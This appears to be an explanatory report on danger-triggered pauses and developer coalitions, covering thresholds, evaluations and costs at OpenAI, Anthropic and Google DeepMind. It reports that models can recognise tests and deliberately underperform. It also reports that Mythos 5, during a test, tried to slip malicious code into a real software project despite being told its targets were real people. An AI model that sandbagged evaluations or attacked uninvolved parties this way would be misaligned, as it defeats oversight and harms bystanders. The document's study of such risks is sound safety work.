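# Danger-triggered pauses and voluntary coalitions among AI developers

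## What is a danger-triggered pause, and what is a coalition of developers meant to add?

A danger-triggered pause is a halt in the training or use of an AI model that begins when tests show that the model is dangerous and ends when its developer can show that the danger is under control. A coalition of AI developers is a group of companies that accept common limits on their work, either by open agreement or by making matching pledges. People propose both because AI companies are building models that may become too capable for anyone to control, and a company that slows down falls behind the others.

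OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an example. On 7 August 2026 the company, which makes ChatGPT, concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company's safety policy labels Critical. Its rivals were probably not far behind. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the competing company Anthropic, thinks the leading American developers are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months. If a company with a three-month lead stops for six weeks while the others carry on, it loses half its lead. After three months it has no lead, and the ability that worried it may appear in a competitor's model anyway, perhaps with weaker protections.

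Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do, or help someone do, something gravely harmful, such as mounting a major cyberattack or making a biological weapon. A danger threshold is a capability level, set in advance, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or pause. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model. OpenAI sorts its safeguards into monitoring, which catches worrying behaviour; alignment, which makes such behaviour less likely; and security, which limits what a model can reach.

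### What a developer can pause

A pause is a halt to named activities, for a set time or until some condition holds. The naming matters, because a developer does several separable things with a model:

- Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large body of data.
- Reinforcement learning is later training in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that score well.
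- Internal use is the running of a model by the developer's own staff and research systems.
- Release is the opening of a model to customers, whether to everybody or to a few chosen partners first.
- Publication is the sharing of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it operates) or of the methods behind it, so that others can build on them.

A developer can pause one part of its AI work while continuing others. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but it continued smaller-scale training. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next flagship model from November 2026 to January 2027 and also let smaller internal research continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Customers may notice nothing, because developers could stop building anything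 more powerful tomorrow and people could still use today's chatbots exactly as before, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

Which activity should stop depends on the danger. Withholding a release keeps criminals from using a model, but it doesn't help if the model misbehaves inside the laboratory or thieves copy it from there. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause in internal use. The company gave some staff a model built for very long tasks, saw kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed, and suspended access. Publishing a model's weights is the hardest of the five activities to reverse, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

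Since the summer of 2026, the industry has preferred the term "pacing" to "pause". Pacing means slowing the growth of capability without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress; companies would take the time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called "pacing" the "more anodyne" term and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

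In practice, "pause" and "pacing" often overlap. OpenAI announced its two-week halt under a title that begins with "Pacing". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but also announces that Anthropic has postponed a pretraining run. These positions are consistent because stopping the whole field is different from deferring one company's run. Anyone who hears that a company has "paused", or refuses to, therefore needs to know which activity is meant.

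### A moratorium by the calendar, and a pause by test result

The best-known call for a pause, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), had no danger trigger. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published this open letter on 22 March, and more than 30,000 people signed it. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and governments were to impose it if the companies could not arrange it quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit.

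The open letter called for a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that only a very small pool of developers would have to stop, that other AI research and existing products could continue, and that the amount of computation used in a training run could serve as a proxy for how powerful the resulting system would be. But the signatories wanted the pause to begin immediately, regardless of any test results.

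No laboratory followed the letter calling for a six-month pause. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that the companies admitted a pause might be necessary but would not or could not say when or how a slowdown might happen.

Amodei, who ran one of the laboratories the letter addressed, thinks in 2026 that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra months well. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any real extent, and he compares studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research but a weaker objection to the letter's own plan, because companies can write common rules and let auditors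 in without having a deceptive model to study.

Some people still advocate an unconditional moratorium. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by members of a research group, argues for a worldwide halt to frontier training that could last a decade or more. States would enforce it by ending production of chips that can train new frontier models, while still allowing chips that can only run approved models.

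A danger-triggered pause starts with a finding about a particular model. 80,000 Hours compares it to rules for building a skyscraper, under which the builder may add floors at full speed but must stop if engineers find a crack in the foundations, and can resume once it is fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written safety policies around thresholds of this general kind. One attraction is that the pause lasts only as long as the developer needs to demonstrate safety, whether that is almost no time or two years. Another is that it largely answers Amodei's question about what to do with the time, because the problem that stops the work is also the one to fix.

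A danger-triggered pause is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and each company currently sets its own thresholds and tests its own models. The pause also tends to come late, because a model that fails an evaluation already exists and could be stolen. Even a perfect trigger would only determine when a company should stop, and the company would still bear the losses from stopping.

### What stopping costs

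The papers that Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in the autumn of 2026 give figures that help show that cost. The company took in $16.29 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That income is not secure, because customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter, which the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects with a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. If that reading is right, having the second-best model for a few months was enough to slow the company's growth. Anthropic itself warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind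 competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

Developers also commit to computing capacity long before they know how much they will need. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036. If it uses less, it pays the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. All of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, total $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic owes this money whether or not a training run goes ahead.

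This pressure is easy to overstate for a short pause. Anthropic has more demand than its computers can serve, and it treats them as one shared pool, so it could presumably use some idle training capacity to serve paying customers. It also held about $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026. It could survive a halt of a few weeks, but a halt of a year or two would be much harder to withstand, because its contracts would keep running while it had no new model to sell.

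Investors also add pressure. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose of responsible AI development. This duty allows directors to pause development but doesn't require them to. David Hsu, a Wharton professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, thinks the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have had a similar concern. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he ruled out a listing in 2026 because he said OpenAI had too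 much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company.

Nobody knows yet how shareholders would treat a serious pause. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning its six-week delay made headlines. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, says index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of how shareholders viewed the delay.

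A pause might drive away people who want to work on the most capable model and attract people who want to work somewhere careful, and there is no good measure of which group is larger. 80,000 Hours lists the best researchers among the things a company loses when a rival has the better model. Amodei reports that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice, and that competitors became more interested in the practice after candidates told them it was the reason.

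Developers fear losing a lead more now that they use AI models to help build more capable successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI says its AI agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If a company paused for a month while a competitor fully automated its research, the company that paused could end up several months behind. This scenario is conjecture, but executives have to plan for it.

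### What a coalition adds

In 2023, staff at the Future of Life Institute believed that the laboratories would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to keep training, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. In 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which similarly describes each company and each country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, defines a pacing agreement as a coordinated commitment among frontier laboratories to slow capability development until safety research catches up.

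If the company with a three-month lead is in a coalition and its competitors stop for the same six weeks, it still has that lead when work resumes. Those competitors have no newer model to draw away its customers and no ongoing work to attract its researchers. The company still has to pay its computing bills, and it still loses the revenue that a new model would have earned. The coalition also doesn't protect its members against developers who never joined, which is why Amodei treats the American lead over China as the limit on how far American companies can slow down.

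A developer can use both a trigger and a coalition, because a trigger is a rule about when to stop and a coalition is a way of reducing what a developer loses by stopping. People often present the two as competing plans, and the objections on both sides seem right. Someone who favours triggers can object that companies waiting for one another may never stop, or may agree on a general slowdown that delays harmless work along with the dangerous kind. Someone who favours a coalition can reply that a lone company will find reasons to relax its threshold as soon as keeping to it hurts the company.

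*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines danger-triggered pauses with a coalition of developers. Under its scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development. The other developers are notified and pause related work too. Researchers then analyse the capability, the companies put precautions in place, and work resumes only once it meets certain safety thresholds. If such a scheme had covered Astra, OpenAI's finding in August would have stopped comparable work at Anthropic and elsewhere, and OpenAI would have kept whatever lead it had.

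The paper describes four versions, which differ in what makes the companies pause. In the loosest, each company pauses voluntarily and only public pressure enforces the pause. In another, the companies agree collectively to pause under certain conditions. In a third, they have one auditor evaluate all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

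Combining the two ideas also makes mistakes more harmful. A false alarm wastes every member's time instead of just one company's, and the other members stop work because of a test they may not have seen. A missed danger is worse too, because every member carries on believing that the alarm would have sounded. *Coordinated Pausing* concludes that the approach is promising but faces practical and legal obstacles, above all the risk that competitors who agree to stop work together will break antitrust law.

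## How does a pause trigger work, from test result to restart?

A pause trigger is a rule that a developer writes before it has a dangerous model. The developer specifies which finding triggers the pause, what work must stop, and what condition must be met before that work restarts. Writing the rule early matters because a company with a valuable new model has a strong motive to interpret a bad test result leniently.

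### Where the idea came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was the first to propose "responsible scaling policies", according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, suggested that each developer publish which model abilities it could handle safely with its existing protections, and at what point it would stop building more capable models until those protections improved.

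Anthropic published the first such policy the same month. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each stricter than the one below. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly blank until it knew more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. (Anthropic replaced that promise with narrower ones in February 2026.) OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises it as limiting release or development according to a model's level of risk.

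Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, popularised the name "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay release or development until they are. The rule requires little of a company until the ability appears, so people who disagree about whether it will ever appear can accept the same rule.

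In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain what it would do as a model approached them. In the strongest clause, the signatories commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The clause contains no exception for a company whose rivals carry on, but each company sets its own thresholds.

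### The links in the chain

A pause trigger has eight parts. OpenAI's rule about hacking, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is a good example of how they work because the company has had to use it.

A **threat model** is an account of how a particular ability could lead to a particular harm. OpenAI tracks a danger only if there is a plausible path to the harm, the ability is measurable, the harm is severe (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), the danger is new compared with the tools of 2021, and the damage would be immediate or irreversible. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model that is dangerous in some other way cannot set off the trigger. The measurability requirement is awkward because it excludes severe dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. OpenAI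 keeps some of these on a separate research list, with weaker obligations.

Without a **danger threshold**, a company could keep testing forever and decide each time that the result wasn't quite alarming enough. OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. Words like "many" and "well-protected" still leave room for argument. Anthropic found its own thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, because models plainly came close to them without clearly passing them.

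**Evaluation.** OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers, and chooses in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. It can add slower investigations, such as laboratory trials or attack exercises by experts. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would do the same. A dangerous model can look safe if they don't try hard enough. Anthropic (2026) lists such lapses in its first year of testing, when some evaluations didn't let the model reason step by step or didn't take the best of several attempts.

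The developer also has to decide whether to pause when test results are uncertain. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI had not yet classified the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the classification in September, after the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them. If the rule had required proof, OpenAI could have carried on as before for about another month.

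A pause trigger needs a **safety buffer**. It has to activate before the model is dangerous, because testing takes time and training continues meanwhile. The calculation of the buffer's size appears after the description of the other steps.

**Decision-maker.** If nobody has a duty to decide whether to pause, training can continue after a bad result. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The decision belongs to the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue, or to someone he designates. Either can act without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

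At High, OpenAI must have suitable security while it develops the model and adequate safeguards before it releases it. At Critical, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this halt ends once OpenAI has written the standard down, although it separately requires that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rule as a commitment to pause model development, but OpenAI first stopped only the activities involving Astra that fell short of its stricter security requirements.

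A company that pauses needs to know which safeguards it must build before it can restart. In 2025 OpenAI set out its High standard at some length but left the Critical standard undefined, as the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. OpenAI said then that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the Astra finding, it was still planning the revision. It had spent the preceding weeks defining tougher security requirements after a security incident in July. A developer that writes its requirements under this kind of pressure will be tempted to require whatever it can finish soonest. Requirements can also be too strict. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that nobody can currently meet the highest standard of security for model weights, which is designed to stop the most capable state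 hackers. A company that made this standard a condition of restarting couldn't restart on its own.

**Restart condition.** OpenAI's staff must list the ways the harm could happen, show how well each safeguard works, and estimate the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then accept the case, ask for more tests, or propose tighter conditions. The model needn't become less capable. In an update for a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) described scoring each danger before and after safeguards. Two months later, the company stopped rerunning capability tests on the protected model, a practice it called flawed, and began assessing each safeguard separately. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in hacking and released it in November 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Without a restart condition, a pause either ends whenever the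 company loses patience or has no clear end, which will make executives very reluctant to begin one.

OpenAI has since added a much faster trigger. Software monitors the company's models during training and testing, and alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also allows for urgent reviews under the Preparedness Framework, but its leaders face no such deadline when they consider a Critical finding.

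### How early must the alarm sound?

Suppose a model's ability, on some useful measure, doubles every four months. The developer tests it every six months and takes two months to analyse the results. In the worst case, the model scores just below the alarm level, or tripwire, and the developer doesn't get the next test result for eight months. That is enough time for two doublings, so the model may be four times as capable by then, and the tripwire must sit at a quarter of the danger level.

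In general, the ability grows by a factor of 2^((interval + analysis) / doubling time) before anyone acts. Over eight months, that factor is 4 with a doubling time of four months, and 16 if the doubling time falls to two. If the danger level were the ability to complete hacking jobs that take a skilled person 160 hours, the tripwire would have to be set at 40-hour jobs in the slower case and 10-hour jobs in the faster one.

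| Test interval and analysis time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months + 2 months | 2.2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 3 months + 2 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 1 month + 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |

The seven-month column matches a March 2025 estimate by METR, which measured the length of software tasks by how long they take a person. It found that the length of task leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace in 2024.

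Figures in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) happen to match the other two columns. Anthropic illustrates a normal year of progress with a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in the efficiency of algorithms, which together give a ninefold increase in "effective compute", or one doubling every 3.8 months. If AI systems doubled the pace of progress, the yearly increase would be 81-fold, or one doubling every 1.9 months. Anthropic would treat the faster pace as a sign of dramatic recursive self-improvement if automated research was a plausible cause. These figures are illustrations, and effective compute measures what goes into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

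The four-month column is probably closer to the position in late 2026, though the evidence is thin. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement, which by its definition is like giving every one of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, but Anthropic points out that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical level is much further off. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024. A fivefold speed-up would shorten a four-month doubling time to about 24 days. Eight months would then contain ten doublings, a factor of 1,024, and no buffer would be wide enough for twice-yearly tests.

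Anthropic has tried a numerical buffer. Under its first policy, it tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months, and it set its alarms at a sixth of the danger level. Because effective compute could grow fourfold between tests, a factor of 1.5 was left to cover analysis and error. That margin lasts about two months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, and less than five weeks if it grows 81-fold.

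Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, admitting that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that margin and that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It instead required informal estimates of how further research would change a model's abilities. It also lengthened the testing interval for improvements made after the main training run from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. That is a sensible reason, since a careless test can miss a danger however often the company repeats it. But with a four-month doubling time and two months of analysis, the longer interval raises the factor from 2.4 to 4. Some analysis takes far longer than two months. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models help with dangerous biology, and found that more powerful models become available before such studies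 finish.

A developer would do better to shorten the delay than just to lower the tripwire. A tripwire set at a sixteenth of the danger level might go off for models that the public has used for a year without harm, and people would learn to ignore it. If a company instead pauses at the first worrying score, when it "cannot rule out" a danger, and does its analysis during the pause, the two months of analysis no longer add to the delay. With tests every six months, the factor falls from 4 to 2.8 in the slower case and from 16 to 8 in the faster one.

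### What the companies' rules now require

The three best-known policies use similar language about thresholds but require quite different things. The table covers the versions from OpenAI (April 2025), Anthropic (July 2026) and Google DeepMind (September 2025).

| | Abilities covered | What crossing a threshold triggers | Training or only release? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Both at Critical; mainly release at High | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse |
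| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Planned protections and published risk analysis; delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Both, in those two situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and a trust as well |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Stronger security and a reviewed safety argument | Mainly release, plus large-scale internal use of some models | Internal governance bodies |

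Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It runs early-warning tests meant to catch a model before it reaches one, which provides a buffer, at least in principle. Its main checkpoint is a review before release, which does little about a model that is already dangerous inside the company. The 2025 version of its policy partly addresses this by extending the review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

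OpenAI has also been moving towards checkpoints. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The work then waits for approval even if no test has gone badly. This is a real improvement on a trigger that depends on an alarm, but the company's own staff still make the judgement, and OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review it.

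OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its protections if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic has changed its rules the most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. In the July 2026 version, the company separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry standard alone. This version has no threshold for hacking, so a finding like OpenAI's about Astra would not by itself cross any threshold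 in the policy. A model that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons would cross one. Anthropic would then have to strengthen its protections and advise policymakers, but the policy states no duty to delay.

Anthropic has a firm duty to delay only for models it calls "highly capable", meaning those that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that come with the doubled pace of progress described above. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This duty ends if Anthropic loses its lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must delay until its own protections are at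 least as good.

In the most likely situation, which falls between these two, several companies are close together and at least one is careless or impossible to check. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its rules don't cover, but it has no obligation to. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to continue. If their case for continuing relies heavily on the risks other developers are creating anyway, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

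## Can danger be measured well enough, and early enough, to set off a pause?

All of these rules depend on somebody measuring a model's dangerous abilities correctly, which is easier for some dangers than for others. Testers can show fairly convincingly that a model can hack, because an attack on a practice network either works or fails. They are much worse at telling whether a model would sabotage its developer's work, or how much it speeds up AI research. For every kind of danger, it's easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks it.

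### Why a pass proves less than a fail

A model fails a dangerous-capability evaluation when it shows the dangerous ability, and passes when it doesn't. One successful attack proves that the model can carry out that attack, but a model that didn't succeed on one attempt may still be capable of it.

Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network one time in twenty. If testers run the attack twelve times, there is a 54% chance that every run fails and the model looks harmless. A criminal who can make a hundred independent attempts undetected has a 99% chance of getting in at least once. More runs reduce this kind of error, but they don't help if the testers used poor tools or gave the model too little time, because those problems affect every run.

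A developer's rule has to specify what happens when the evidence is limited. OpenAI based its "cannot rule out" finding about Astra on test results and expert assessments, according to SiliconANGLE.

### Where the errors come from

Testers may miss some of what a model can do if they don't give it good enough software tools, enough time, or a person to steer it when it gets stuck. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found in September 2026 that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. By December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, had seen the same model take over a hardened practice network in every completed run. The results don't strictly conflict, because the targets were different and the institute's setup gave the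 model some unintended help. But anyone who had seen only the first result would have underestimated what the model could do.

A benchmark can also saturate, when models score so close to full marks that it no longer separates a dangerous model from a merely good one. On Irregular's shorter exercises, Astra averaged 100% both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The next model can't score higher on these exercises, even if it is much better.

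Anthropic has had the same trouble with its tests of whether a model can do research on its own. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that by February 2026 Anthropic's models were doing too well on most of these tests for the results to be informative, and the company based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but METR did not think the company had adequately supported that conclusion.

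Even an accurate score can be weak evidence about harm. In a biology exercise for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. But no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that this result doesn't cross the company's second biology threshold, but asks what higher number would have. The question is fair, because without a set number a developer can easily avoid concluding that a threshold has been crossed. Scores also depend on small choices in a test's design. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company warned in November that results can change with the order of the answers or with a switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

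Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic thinks this may happen more often than its researchers can detect, and that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Tests can also make a model's behaviour look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in practice, so such tests have some value for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave.

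A release test comes too late for dangers that arise while a company is training a model or using it internally. Testing can itself be dangerous. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that during a hacking exercise run by the UK institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The attempt failed, but the institute's later investigation found that the model would continue even when repeatedly informed that its targets were real people uninvolved in the test.

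Outside testers could catch some of these dangers earlier if they didn't have to wait for a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* piloted this approach by assessing the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally during one month.

### The UK test of Astra

The best recent evidence about a danger threshold comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK institute spent five months building. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional firm doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. Unlike the institute's earlier practice networks, this one has no planted route for the attacker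 to find.

Each model started on an attacker's computer with network access but no login credentials. It had to gain control of the research systems by recovering an administrator's credential. The institute gave it this goal and no hints. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times come from Help Net Security.

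| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Several conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated defences, but no security team watched it or responded. One of the main Windows protections for credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's setup also let the models directly reach internal services, when they should have had to break through other machines first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the Cyber Security Centre's Peter Haigh warned against treating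 the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

A bigger budget, better tools or human help could also have improved the results, and the institute thinks the models can probably do more than it saw, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The result supports OpenAI's judgement about Astra. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the institute considers its findings consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High, never succeeded. Zero Energy comes close to testing one of the two routes to the Critical level, which is to attack hardened targets in new ways when given only a goal. It is a much weaker test of the other route, which involves unknown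 flaws in many real systems.

However, the institute did not publish its result until 1 December, nearly four months after OpenAI first said that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI had released both models by then, so a company that waited for this kind of independent confirmation would have got it too late to delay the release. The released Astra may also have been more capable than the version OpenAI was assessing in August.

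Forecasts didn't solve this problem either. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that leading models succeeded at apprentice-level hacking tasks around 50 per cent of the time. Engadget reports that the institute expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy.

### Results on both sides of a threshold

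Hacking ability is comparatively easy to measure. When Anthropic explained its February 2026 policy revision, it said the science of evaluation was too immature to settle whether some models had crossed its thresholds. It gave the example of biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests of knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to argue strongly that it was high. A laboratory trial the company supported also gave ambiguous results.

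Anthropic added the relevant safeguards as a precaution, but it was too uncertain to make a strong case for other companies and governments to act. This is a serious problem for a coalition, because a company can be cautious about its own model on a suspicion, but its rivals will want better evidence before they stop work as well.

Ambiguous results also let a company decide in its own favour. GovAI points out that Anthropic's old promise to pause gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold.

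Even a numerical threshold can be disputed, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research was in November 2026. That threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that its models were improving at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The threshold is near the middle of METR's range.

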